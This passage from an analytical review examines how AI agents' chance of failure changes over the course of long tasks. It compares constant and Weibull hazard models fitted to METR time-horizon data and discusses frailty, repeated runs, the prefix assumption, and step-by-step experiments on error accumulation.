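The proposal also predicts the horizon for any other success rate q, which is ln(q)/ln(0.5) half-lives. That is about a third of a half-life for 80%, a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is 0.25 rather than the predicted 0.32, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. If all horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach a given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

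Ord drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents and informally judged that they fitted about as well overall as METR's own curves, better for some agents and worse for others. He preferred the exponential because it has one adjustable number instead of two, and he left a formal comparison to later work. His proposed hazard is per human minute, so it would be constant per step or per machine-minute only if agents worked through a task at a steady pace relative to people.

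### A falling hazard

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The shape parameter k was below 1 for every model, which would mean that the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. Ord accepted this conclusion in February in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

Ord changed his mind because every model's shape was significantly below 1, with most around 0.6. The better fit alone was not enough, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. Newer models had about the same shape as older ones and improved by having a lower hazard throughout the task. People had a shape of 0.37, so their hazard appeared to fall faster than the models'.

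Estimates for individual models are noisy. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a more human shape because its 50% horizon was excellent and its 80% horizon only average, but the fitted shape was ordinary, which puzzled him.

The shape of the hazard curve matters most to people who need high reliability or who assign very long tasks. The table compares a constant hazard with a Weibull hazard (shape parameter 0.6) for an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours.

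| | Constant hazard | Weibull shape of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 39 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 18 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 1.7 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 99.9% horizon | 10 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| Success on 16-hour tasks | 0.4% | 9% |

With the human shape and the same 50% horizon, success on 16-hour tasks would be 22%. METR's shortest tasks take about a second, so the 0.13-second figure isn't a serious prediction, but it shows how far outside the data the formula must be extrapolated to reach such success rates.

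METR's curve is a third candidate. According to Ord, it fitted slightly better than the Weibull in Hamilton's comparison, but the Weibull gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data, and he considers 99% horizons very uncertain. In Barry's comparison for METR (2026), the Weibull and most versions of METR's curve predicted results on unseen tasks about equally well.

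Testing agents on more short tasks would help to choose between the curves, but it would take many tasks because the predictions are close. For the two-hour agent, a Weibull with a shape of 0.6 predicts a 96% success rate on one-minute tasks. METR's curve, if it is equally steep at the 50% point, predicts 98%. In 100 different one-minute tasks, we would therefore expect about four failures under the Weibull and two under METR's curve.

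### Averaging over tasks

The apparent fall in the hazard may come from averaging over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 1 per hour, half have a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour, and both kinds come in every length.

| Length of task | Success, hard tasks | Success, easy tasks | Success, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37% | 90% | 64% |
| 2 hours | 14% | 82% | 48% |
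| 3 hours | 5% | 74% | 40% |

No task's hazard falls, but the average hazard does, because most runs on hard tasks fail early. If we read the last column as a single survival curve, 36% of runs fail in the first hour, 25% of the survivors fail in the second and 17% of those still left fail in the third. A Weibull curve through the success rates for one-hour and two-hour tasks would have a shape parameter of 0.71. According to Ruiqi Zhao, Hamilton found values of 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models.

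The hidden difference between tasks, here a factor of ten in the hazard, is called a frailty. Demographers and survival analysts have long known about the effect, and Ord warned of it in a footnote to his original proposal. He wrote that some tasks are probably harder per minute than others, so the hazard could be constant within every task without appearing constant in the aggregate.

Frailty also weakens the argument that later changed his mind. The models attempted largely the same tasks, so a wide spread of difficulty would push every model's shape parameter below 1. Finding that result in every model is therefore not much stronger evidence than finding it in a few.

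The comparison with people is also flawed because each AI has its own curve, whereas the human curve combines people of different ability. In METR's original study, people completed about half of 90-minute tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. A constant hazard would predict only 0.4% for the longer tasks. (Ord's paper gives 6.25% because it halves the success rate at each doubling of length instead of squaring it.) But a mixture of stronger and weaker people, each with a constant hazard, could also produce a slow decline. So the gap between 0.37 and 0.6 doesn't establish that people are better than AIs at recovering from mistakes.

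### Differences between tasks and the 80% horizon

Differences in difficulty also affect the time horizon. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a model in which tasks that take humans the same time can be easier or harder for AI. The model gives a typical 80% horizon, for a task of average difficulty for its length, and a marginal 80% horizon, for a task picked at random from those of that length. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon was 21.1 minutes and the marginal horizon was 0.8 minutes.

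The gap arises because a high success rate has more room to fall than to rise. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of completing a typical task of some length. Two other kinds of task, equally common and of the same length, have odds of success 20 times better and 20 times worse. The agent's success rates on them are 99% and 17%, so its average over all three is 65%. The average would reach 80% only on much shorter tasks. If the agent's success rate on the typical task is instead 50%, the other two rates are 95% and 5%, so the average is also 50%.

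Moss first argued that METR's 80% horizons are roughly typical horizons and therefore overstate what AI can do by about a factor of ten. METR staff replied in the comments that their curve is closer to the marginal kind, because they fit it to all runs at each length and never single out tasks of average difficulty. Moss conceded that METR's figure isn't the typical horizon but doubted that it is the marginal one. For a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, the typical horizon was about 110 minutes, METR's was 42 minutes and the marginal horizon was 5 minutes.

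Some of the apparent spread in difficulty may be error in the human times. According to Nguyen and Fithian, experts set the times for the 29% of METR's tasks that had no valid human measurement, and Moss's model treats those times as exact. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model that handles these tasks separately. It also gives marginal horizons, but its 80% horizons for the leading models were about twice METR's. So analysts who agree on the definition still get very different 80% horizons from METR's data, depending on how they treat the uncertain times.

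The marginal horizon is the relevant one for a customer who gives an agent a random selection of work. Neither horizon is much use to someone with a single weekly task. They would do better to run the agent on that task several times.

### What a horizon curve leaves open

Zhao worked out which hazards are compatible with a given curve. In the model, each task has its own frailty, Z, and the agent's chance of completing a task of length t is

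p = exp(−Z(t/s)^k).

All tasks share the scale s and the shape k. The frailty can vary between tasks in any way, as long as its distribution is the same at every task length. METR's curve is the average of p over all tasks, and β is its steepness. Zhao proves that some distribution of frailty produces exactly that curve if and only if k is at least β.

Differences in difficulty between tasks can make the curve shallower than the hazard within each task would, but never steeper. If β is 0.8, the hazard within tasks could fall slightly (k = 0.8), stay constant (k = 1) or rise steeply (k = 2). With the right spread of difficulty, all three would give the same success rate at every length, so running more tasks once each wouldn't distinguish them.

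The same limit applies to Weibull fits. Hamilton's fitted shape of 0.6 shows only that the shape within tasks is at least 0.6. Zhao also simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but differed in difficulty, and a Weibull fit to the results had a shape of 0.53.

Readers can do a rough version of this check with published horizons. If an agent's 80% horizon is more than a quarter of its 50% horizon, β is above 1, and in Zhao's model the hazard within tasks must rise. If it is a quarter or less, β is at most 1 and the hazard could be constant. Claude Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, so its β is about 0.6 and its hazard could be falling, constant or rising.

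### Running the same task more than once

Repeated runs show how much tasks differ. If an agent has a chance p of completing a task, two independent runs both succeed with probability p², which is exp(−2Z(t/s)^k). This equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. For a one-hour task, that length is two hours if the hazard is constant (k = 1), 1.4 hours if k is 2 and 3.2 hours if k is 0.6.

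For example, in the mixture of easy and hard tasks above, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 14% of the time if the task is hard and 82% if it is easy, for an average of 48%. Single runs of two-hour tasks also succeed 48% of the time, as expected when every task has a constant hazard.

For a given horizon curve, k is higher when runs of the same task agree more often. Frequent agreement means that the tasks differ widely, which flattens the curve, so the hazard within each task must rise faster than the curve suggests.

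Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI attempted the same task repeatedly in METR's data, all its runs had the same result in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, with a chance of success that depended only on the AI and the length of the task, this would have happened in about 60% of cases. They gave less weight to tasks with many runs because the repeats added little to their estimates. Zhao used the agreement between runs to estimate k.

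Zhao also cites 2026 work by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría on the task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding. Averaged across models, the ordinary 50% horizon was 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as this length. Zhao's formula for the ratio is 4^(1/k), so the ratio would be 4 under a constant hazard (k = 1), and the observed ratio corresponds to a k of about 1.6. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, the ratio would be about 8 for an agent with a β of 0.8.

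Merlet Echavarría treats the ratio as a gap in reliability. An agent with a two-hour horizon would have a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts only on tasks of about 50 minutes. A reliability tracker at Princeton also reports that every model solves substantially more tasks at least once than it solves every time.

Repeated runs can also indicate whether the hazard rises or falls, without the Weibull formula. If the average hazard within tasks never rises, two runs of the same task should both succeed no more often than a single run succeeds on tasks twice as long. If both succeed more often than that, the average hazard must rise over at least some lengths. The comparison still requires independent runs and the same spread of difficulty at every length.

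### The evidence in METR's runs

Zhao applied the method to two public releases of METR's data, an older one with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228. The two releases share 155 tasks, so they aren't independent tests. The table covers the frontier models, which Zhao defines as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. It shows how many of them have a 95% confidence interval for k entirely above 1, which indicates a rising hazard if the method's assumptions hold.

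| Data in the analysis | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, all pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks of up to four hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only human-timed tasks | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated times | too little data | 0 of 6 |

Some estimates in the first row are far above 1. For GPT-5, k is about 3.7 in the older release and 2.2 in the newer one. None of the intervals that Zhao treats as formal evidence lies entirely below 1. Repeated runs therefore don't support a falling hazard, although many intervals are too wide to rule one out.

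Zhao compared runs from different batches because runs launched together may fail together, for instance because of a faulty server. Such shared failures would make tasks look more different than they are and raise k. The comparison removes the effect of problems confined to one batch, but only half of the frontier models in the newer release had enough data for it. Zhao also tested directly for extra agreement within batches and found none, but in simulations with a correlation of 0.1, the test detected it at most 13% of the time.

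The results for human-timed tasks are the best reason to doubt that the hazard rises. With only those tasks, none of the ten frontier models in the newer release has an interval for k entirely above 1. This doesn't show that the hazard is constant, because using fewer tasks makes the estimates less precise. But the estimates also change. Across all eligible models in the newer release, the median k is about 1.5 with all tasks, 1.3 with only human-timed tasks and 1.0 with only tasks whose times were estimated. The last figure covers fewer models, but it is still odd that the estimate from all tasks is higher than both of the others.

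Zhao suggests two possible causes, errors in the human times and a mix of tasks that changes with task length, but can't tell whether either is responsible. Errors alone don't easily explain the pattern, since random errors in measured times would normally make k look too low. When Zhao corrected for them using Barry's estimates of their size, the median k for frontier models in the newer release rose from 1.9 to 2.3. A change in the mix is plausible because few of METR's longest tasks have human timings. If tasks with estimated times are harder or easier than others of the same recorded length, the curve would bend as they become more common at longer lengths, even if the hazard within each task stayed the same.

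The choice of tasks also matters for single runs. GPT-5's curve has a β of 1.11 in the older release, which by itself implies a rising hazard in Zhao's model, but 0.79 in the newer release, which does not. GPT-5 is the same in both, so the measured shape must depend partly on the tasks or on the software around it. Leaving out tasks that every model solves, or that none solves, can also distort the result. In simulations, doing so pushed the estimates towards a falling hazard.

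According to Zhao, an anonymous 2026 paper, *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, used METR's repeated runs in a different way and also found shapes above 1. This agreement makes it less likely that the result comes from a mistake in one team's method. But both analyses used the same runs and assume that difficulty is distributed the same way among long tasks as among short ones.

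### The prefix assumption

Reading k as a hazard within a task also requires assuming that the first part of a long task is as hard as it would be as a separate task (the prefix assumption). METR's data can't confirm this because each task has only one length.

Suppose an agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of two-hour tasks, and all tasks of the same length are equally hard. If the prefix assumption holds, then out of 100 runs of a two-hour task, 20 fail in the first hour and 30 of the remaining 80 fail in the second, so the hazard rises, with a k of about 1.6. But two-hour tasks could be harder than one-hour tasks from the first minute. The agent would also complete 50% of them if 29 runs failed in the first hour and 21 of the remaining 71 failed in the second. The chance of failing would then be about 29% in each hour, so the hazard would be constant.

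Someone who can watch the agent for only one of the two hours would catch most of the failures by watching the second hour in the first case and the first hour in the second case. Repeating the runs wouldn't help them choose the hour, because every two-hour task has a 50% chance of success in both cases.

Zhao proves a general version of this result. If making a task longer never raises the agent's chance of completing it, a single survival curve fits its success rates at different lengths. A model that treats each shorter version of the task as the beginning of the longer one then fits the end results exactly, whatever happens during the actual runs. No statistical method that uses only the end results can show whether the runs followed that model.

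End results can refute the prefix assumption in special cases, most simply when the success rate is higher on longer tasks. Repeated runs can reveal a few others. Suppose an agent always completes half of the short tasks and never completes the other half, but has a 50% chance on every long task. Its average success rate is 50% at both lengths, but for the assumption to hold, some tasks that were impossible when short would have to become possible when longer.

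A more likely problem is that longer tasks are harder from the start, perhaps because they come with longer instructions or more files to read. This would usually go unnoticed because it makes success fall more steeply with length, as a rising hazard would, and it would make the measured k too large. In a simple version that Zhao describes, the measured k is the sum of the k within a run and the effect of length. A measured k of 1.6 could then come from a constant hazard, which contributes 1, and a length effect of 0.6.

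Without the prefix assumption, a k above 1 means only that an agent's risk of failure on a task grows faster than the task's human time. This could happen because errors build up during a run, or because tasks that take people longer are harder for AI in every minute. METR's data are compatible with both explanations.

Nguyen and Fithian found a flat region in METR's data between 2 and 30 minutes, which is another reason not to read a horizon curve as showing how a single run unfolds. If every shorter task were the beginning of a longer one, agents would almost never fail between minute 2 and minute 30, and would then start failing again. It is more plausible that METR's half-hour tasks happen to be about as easy as its two-minute ones.

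To test the prefix assumption, evaluators would need tasks of different lengths that begin the same way, and a record of whether each run was still correct at a fixed point. The most sensitive test is to give an agent the same task at two lengths and compare its success on the shared part. Zhao ran this test on an artificial task with checkable steps and found that the assumption did not hold.

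## Experiments that score each step, token and turn

To find where in a run an agent goes wrong, researchers need tasks in which a program can check the work along the way. Most such tasks are small and artificial, but they let an experimenter change one thing, such as the length of the task, and measure the effect on steps that stay the same.

### The same steps in a short and a long task

In Zhao's task, the model starts from a given number. At each step it multiplies the current number by one value and adds another, looking up both values in lists in the prompt. A 24-step task is the first half of a 48-step task, with the same starting number and the same values. Under the prefix assumption, a model would do equally well on the first 24 steps of both tasks.

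Zhao ran four experiments, each with 100 new chains and eight attempts per chain at each length. Zhao finalized the main tests and the code before seeing the results, but didn't file the plans with an outside registry. The table shows how much worse the models did on the shared steps when those steps were part of the longer task.

| Experiment | Model | Lengths | Drop on shared steps, in percentage points (95% interval) |
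|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, more random output | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Decomposition | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 (5.1 to 14.1) |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 (26.0 to 36.7) |

In the pilot, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those steps were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when they were the first half of a 48-step task. It did worse in the longer task on 65 chains, better on 17 and equally well on 18.

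Most of Qwen3-8B's decline on the longer task came near the end of the steps that both tasks shared. Under the recommended settings, the longer task made no difference over the first six steps and only a 2-point difference over the first 18. Of the runs that were still correct, 1.8% failed on steps 19 to 24 when the task ended at step 24, and 13.4% failed when it continued to step 48. The sums were identical, so a per-step failure rate measured on short tasks can be several times too low for the same steps in a long one.

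The longer task has longer lists than the shorter one and also asks for more results. To separate these effects, the decomposition experiment gave Qwen3-8B lists of 48 values with an extra sentence asking for only the first 24 results. Another version added the same sentence to lists of 24 values to measure the effect of the sentence itself. Longer lists lowered accuracy by 11.5 points. Asking for more results lowered it by 1.3 points, with an interval from −3.5 to 5.8, and the extra sentence raised it by 3.3 points. The replication had found a slightly larger drop from asking for more results, 3.7 points.

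The longer lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt, far fewer than researchers usually consider a long input. But the model also wrote 1.42 times as many tokens with the longer lists. Zhao can't tell whether it failed because it had more entries to search or because its reasoning was longer.

The second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, got the first 24 steps right every time in a trial run at the original lengths, so Zhao doubled both lengths. Longer lists again had the largest effect, at 16.9 points, but asking for more steps now lowered accuracy by 11.4 points. Some of that 11.4-point drop may come from 69 of the 800 longest runs, which ended without a readable answer. If all 69 had been correct on the first 48 steps, the total drop would still be at least 22.8 points, but the part due to asking for more steps could be as small as 2.7 points.

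These experiments also show, without the prefix assumption, that the hazard rises within a run. If the hazard per step were constant, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot's 48-step runs, the success rate was about 50 percentage points below this prediction. For gpt-oss-20b, over 96 steps, it was 13 points below the corresponding prediction. The test shows that risk builds up faster in the second half for at least some chains, but not that it does so for all of them or at every step.

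A benchmark that scored only end results would mix this rise with the extra difficulty of longer tasks. Under the recommended settings, Zhao's Weibull analysis gave a shape parameter of about 7.5 from end results and 4.2 within the 48-step runs. The size of the gap is unreliable because the method tends to overestimate the shape from end results, but a higher value from end results is expected when longer tasks are harder from an early stage.

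Zhao also gave the model the second half of the chain as a new task, starting from the correct 24th number. The model's failure rate on each group of six steps returned to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as in an ordinary 24-step task. This suggests that users could benefit from splitting up long jobs, provided that somebody can check the intermediate result.

Zhao tested whether length does more harm when each sum needs the previous result than when the sums are independent, and the answer depended on the scale. Doubling the length lowered accuracy on the first 24 sums by more percentage points for chains (9.5) than for independent sums (3.6). But accuracy on the independent sums started at 99.9%, so their odds of success fell from roughly 1,000 to 1 to 26 to 1, a larger proportional drop than for chains. Zhao calls the result inconclusive.

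### Accuracy after a mistake

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models an even simpler task. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The prompt supplies all the knowledge and planning, so any failure should come from mistakes in carrying out the steps.

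In the main experiment, seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters were told to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, so accuracy on the first step is a poor predictor of accuracy on later ones.

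Sinha and colleagues also measured the accuracy of each turn and found that it fell as the runs went on. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The hazard, by contrast, includes only runs that have not yet failed. Accuracy per turn can fall because runs with no errors so far become more likely to fail, or because a growing share of runs contain an error and errors lead to more errors.

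To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history before testing the models on turn 100. With an entirely correct history, the smaller models still did worse than on turn 1, so their hazard apparently rises. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But all these models did worse as the researchers inserted more errors into the history, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. So for the largest models, the hazard of a first error may stay low and flat for 100 turns while average accuracy per turn falls.

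Reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3: versions that reason before answering did equally well on turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The effect may therefore matter less for current agents, most of which reason. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed published agent failures on three benchmarks with more realistic tasks, and judged that between 20% and 48% of them resembled self-conditioning. These judgements are imprecise because it is often unclear which step of a real task was wrong.

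The same distinction affects a result in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, which tested nine models in 10,664 runs on tasks such as keeping account balances and editing a string of letters. In its longer runs, mean accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. The paper interprets this drop as a rising hazard, but it also reports that agents rarely recovered from an error. In the editing task, one wrong edit makes every later result wrong.

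If no run ever recovered, accuracy at each step would be the share of runs with no error yet. About 42% of runs would have failed by the middle of the first third, and only 24% of the remaining runs would fail between then and the middle of the last third, so the hazard would fall steeply. We can't tell from the two averages whether agents were becoming more error-prone or just carrying old errors forward. That would require knowing the accuracy among runs that were still correct.

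That study has better evidence of rising risk from a task in which the agent follows a chain of links, using a tool to reveal each one. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on 87% of 8-link chains and 13% of 16-link chains. If the hazard were constant, it would be expected to succeed on 75% of the longer ones. The scores are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so each is probably based on only 15 runs, but a drop this large is unlikely to be chance. The 16-link chains could still have been harder from the start.

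Counting steps instead of turns can also change how different two models look. In another test, Sinha and colleagues looked for the most additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. At those lengths, both failed about 20% of turns because of the 80% threshold, but GPT-5 failed about once in 9,700 steps and Claude about once in 1,900.

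The error rate per step also depends on how many steps share a turn, so a single rate would not describe either Qwen3-32B or Gemma3-12B. With the total number of steps fixed, Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns. Gemma3-12B did best with very short or very long turns and badly with medium ones.

### Accuracy over longer texts

In *Staying on Task*, Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026) tested how well models keep up a repetitive job as the text gets longer. The models had to transform every record in a document, for example by working out each sum in a long list or sorting each row of codes. The input and required output together ranged from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, split about evenly between the two. Seven open models completed the full test, with their reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

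Average accuracy fell by 63% between the shortest and the longest documents. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 0.909 to 0.554, and Falcon-H1 fell from 0.719 to 0.036.

This accuracy is the share of output records that are exactly right, averaged first within each document and then across documents, so it is already a rate per record. DeepSeek got 9.1% of records wrong in the shortest documents and 44.6% in the longest, about five times as many. If records are the same size at every length, its errors per token also rose about fivefold. The paper doesn't give enough detail for an exact rate per token, because records differ in size between tasks and the average gives every task equal weight. Dividing 1 minus accuracy by the length of the document would be a mistake, because it treats the rate as a number of failures. For DeepSeek, it would give 0.023 failures per 1,000 tokens in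 the shortest documents and 0.0035 in the longest, as if the model became more than six times as reliable.

The unit for counting errors matters here too. In the versions without numbered records, the scoring program matches the output to the answers by position, so if the model leaves out one record, everything after it can count as wrong. With numbered records, the same omission counts as one error.

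At the longest length, DeepSeek completed 41 of 240 documents without an error, and four of the seven models completed none. But 41 is far more than DeepSeek's accuracy would suggest. If it had an independent 55.4% chance of getting each record right, it would almost never complete a document of even 20 records, and these documents have hundreds or thousands. Its errors must have been concentrated in some documents, largely because the tasks differed so much. It got 96% of records right in arithmetic and only 26% in rearranging tables.

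Longer documents contain more tokens and more operations, so either could cause the fall in accuracy. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* tried to separate the two by keeping the number of operations fixed and showing the model a shortened history. Success then fell faster as tasks got longer, which the paper takes as evidence that the number of steps, rather than the amount of text, causes the decline.

The evidence from other experiments is mixed. In Zhao's experiment, longer lists hurt the model's performance when the number of results it had to give stayed the same. Sinha and colleagues found that keeping only the most recent turns in view improved accuracy, but their task requires only the latest total from earlier turns. Cutting the history also removes working that might be useful, not just text, so it doesn't cleanly test whether tokens or steps are the better unit.

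### More turns for the same task

Splitting a task over several turns can lower success even if the total amount of instruction stays about the same. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Philippe Laban and others, 2025) divided complete instructions into pieces and revealed them one turn at a time to 15 models. The models did much worse than when they received everything at once. Their aptitude, a measure of how well they do at their best, fell by 16% on average. Most of the drop in performance came from lower reliability, meaning that results varied more when the same task was repeated.

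The researchers traced the problem partly to models that proposed a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on their own wrong attempts. This suggests that the risk comes from the model having to respond before it knows what the user wants, not from the additional turn itself.

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, by contrast, every instruction is complete when it arrives. Models did better with one instruction per turn than with all of them in a single prompt, at every task length tested. As tasks got longer, success fell at about the same rate either way.

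Several 2026 studies repeated the conversation experiment with newer models or other tasks.

- *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found a loss in all five of its models, especially on tasks involving databases and calls to other software. The best models on complete instructions were not always the ones that lost least.
- *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the same problem in questions that require several facts, whether or not the model could search for documents. It reports that a strong model can lose its entire advantage over a weaker one.
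- *Found in Conversation* (2026) measured a drop of at least 31% and then trained the models to avoid it. Training recovered between 75% and 100% of the gap. On the database task, for example, success in conversation rose from between 25% and 40% to between 51% and 82%.

The success of training means that a failure rate per turn measured in 2025 may say little about a model trained for conversation.

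These experiments give one score for each conversation. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) scores every answer in conversations based on real patients' questions. GPT-5's average fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones, while GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Some models' scores then levelled off, but Llama's fell at every turn. The later averages cover fewer conversations, with 238 at the third question and 40 at the sixth. Follow-up questions may also be harder, so the drop in scores doesn't isolate the effect of an additional turn.

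### Damage to documents over many edits

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests models on repeated edits to the same document. It uses real documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes and music notation. A model makes a change, such as splitting a ledger into several files, and is then told to undo it. A perfect model would return the original document after each round trip, so a program can measure the damage without a human answer key. Every edit takes place in a new session, so the model never sees its earlier conversation, but damage from earlier edits stays in the document.

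After 20 edits, the three strongest of the 19 models had lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all models was 50%. In individual runs, most round trips left most documents nearly intact, although the average curves look like slow, steady decay. About 80% of the total damage came from a few round trips that each lost at least 10 percentage points, which Laban and colleagues call critical failures.

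They report how many runs had suffered a critical failure after a given number of edits, whereas a survival curve shows how many had not. The hazard for GPT-5.4 in the last column is calculated from their figures.

| Edits so far | Runs with a critical failure | Hazard per round trip since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| 6 | 30.1% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 42.5% | 9.3% |
| 14 | 48.2% | 5.1% |
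| 20 | 55.2% | 4.7% |

The hazard falls by two-thirds, but this doesn't mean the model gets better at editing a document as it goes along. Some fields are much easier than others, so the runs that survive are increasingly the easy ones. Seventeen of the 19 models, for instance, handled Python code almost without loss. Most documents also have fewer than ten pairs of edits, which the experiment repeats, so the later round trips often involve edits the model has already completed safely on that document.

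A short test would have missed large differences between models. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both preserved about 91% of the content after two edits, but after 20 edits, GPT-5 had preserved 48% and Kimi 64%.

### What correlated errors do to long tasks

Khanal and colleagues argue that an agent's errors are positively correlated, because a confused agent tends to stay confused, and that this makes success on long tasks exponentially less likely. Suppose a task has T steps, each fails with probability ε, and the covariance between failures on any two steps is ρε². *Beyond pass@1* gives this upper limit on the chance that every step succeeds:

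P(all succeed) ≤ exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2).

The limit falls as the correlation rises, but for a fixed average error rate it should rise. Suppose two steps each fail 10% of the time. Both succeed 81% of the time if the failures are independent, and 90% of the time if the steps always fail together. In the second case ρ is 9, and the formula gives an upper limit of 75%, which can't be right because the actual success rate is 90%.

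In longer tasks, bunching has the same effect whenever it comes from some runs having higher error rates than others. An agent with an independent 1% chance of error on each of 100 steps completes 37% of its runs without an error. If half of the runs instead have an error rate of 0.1% per step and the other half 1.9%, the average is still 1%, but 53% of runs are error-free. If all the errors fall in one run out of every hundred, 99% of runs are error-free.

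The document experiments show the same thing. GPT-5.4 had a critical failure in 13.9% of first round trips. If that rate had held for all ten round trips, 78% of runs would have had at least one critical failure, but only 55% did.

Self-conditioning is a different kind of dependence, in which an error makes later errors more likely. It lowers the average accuracy per step, and it makes recovery less likely in tasks where an agent could repair its mistakes. It can't reduce the chance of a flawless run, because that depends only on what happens before the first mistake.

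Khanal and colleagues support their claim with two models whose success fell faster than compounding would predict. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so with four times as many steps it should complete 33% of long ones, but it completed only 22%. The factor of four is an assumption, and a factor of 5.4 would match the result even if errors were independent. With the same factor of four, eight of the ten models in the study's main table did better on long tasks than compounding predicts. On medium tasks, where the paper assumes a factor of two, six of the ten did worse. Across the ten models, success did not consistently fall faster than it would if errors were independent.

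The paper's other evidence is that agents fail earlier in longer tasks. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before it completed the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. The paper attributes this to correlated errors, but errors that build up during a run don't easily explain such early failures. A simpler explanation is that long tasks are harder from the start, as in Zhao's experiments, or have larger first subtasks.

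### A hazard that rises per step and falls per human-minute

The hazard per step rose within Zhao's runs, whereas Weibull fits to METR's data show a hazard that falls as human time increases. Both results could be true because they come from different models and tasks, but both patterns could also appear in the same set of runs.

This can happen, for example, when tasks that take people much longer need only somewhat more steps. In one example from *Beyond pass@1*, a successful agent fixes a simple bug in 4 to 6 steps, and a person would need up to five minutes. In another, the agent adds login checks to a web application in 15 to 25 steps, and a person would need 30 to 120 minutes. The number of steps rises about fourfold, while the human time rises at least sixfold and perhaps far more.

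The next table uses invented numbers in which human time quadruples whenever the number of steps doubles. All tasks of the same length are equally hard, and a Weibull shape of 1.5 makes the hazard rise with each step.

| Steps | Human time | Success | Average hazard per step since the row above | Average hazard per human-minute since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 minutes | 90% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
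| 10 | 20 minutes | 75% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 80 minutes | 45% | 5.2% | 0.9% |

The hazard more than doubles when measured per step but falls by more than half when measured per human-minute. In general, if the number of steps grows in proportion to human time raised to the power a, a Weibull shape of k per step becomes ka per human-minute. Here a is 0.5, so a shape of 1.5 per step becomes 0.75 per human-minute. An analyst with only the human times would conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

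Frailty, the hidden differences in difficulty between tasks, can have the same effect even if steps are exactly proportional to human-minutes. The critical failures in edited documents may be an example, since the hazard could fall for the whole collection while rising for each document.

The failure of the prefix assumption makes the fitted hazard rise more than the true hazard does, so it doesn't help to explain a falling hazard. If METR's tasks resemble Zhao's in this respect, either one of the other two effects must outweigh this one, or the hazard within those tasks really does fall.

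To decide between these explanations, an experiment would need tasks with known human completion times, a record of the first serious error in each run, and an estimate of how long a human would take to do the work before that error. None of the experiments described here has all three.

### From artificial tasks to real work

Steps are an unusually good unit in the experiments by Zhao and by Sinha and colleagues, because every step is nearly the same size and there is only one correct path. In real software work, one step may read a file and the next may delete a database. An increase in failures per step could then arise because agents take their riskiest actions late in a run, even if they perform each kind of action equally well throughout.

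Artificial tasks are also scored more strictly than ordinary work. Sinha and colleagues count a run as failed from its first mistake, even if the mistake is later corrected. But in the coding study from the first section, most successful runs had recovered from at least one error. A hazard rate based on first errors will therefore tend to overstate the risk of failing at ordinary work, except where a single mistake does permanent harm.

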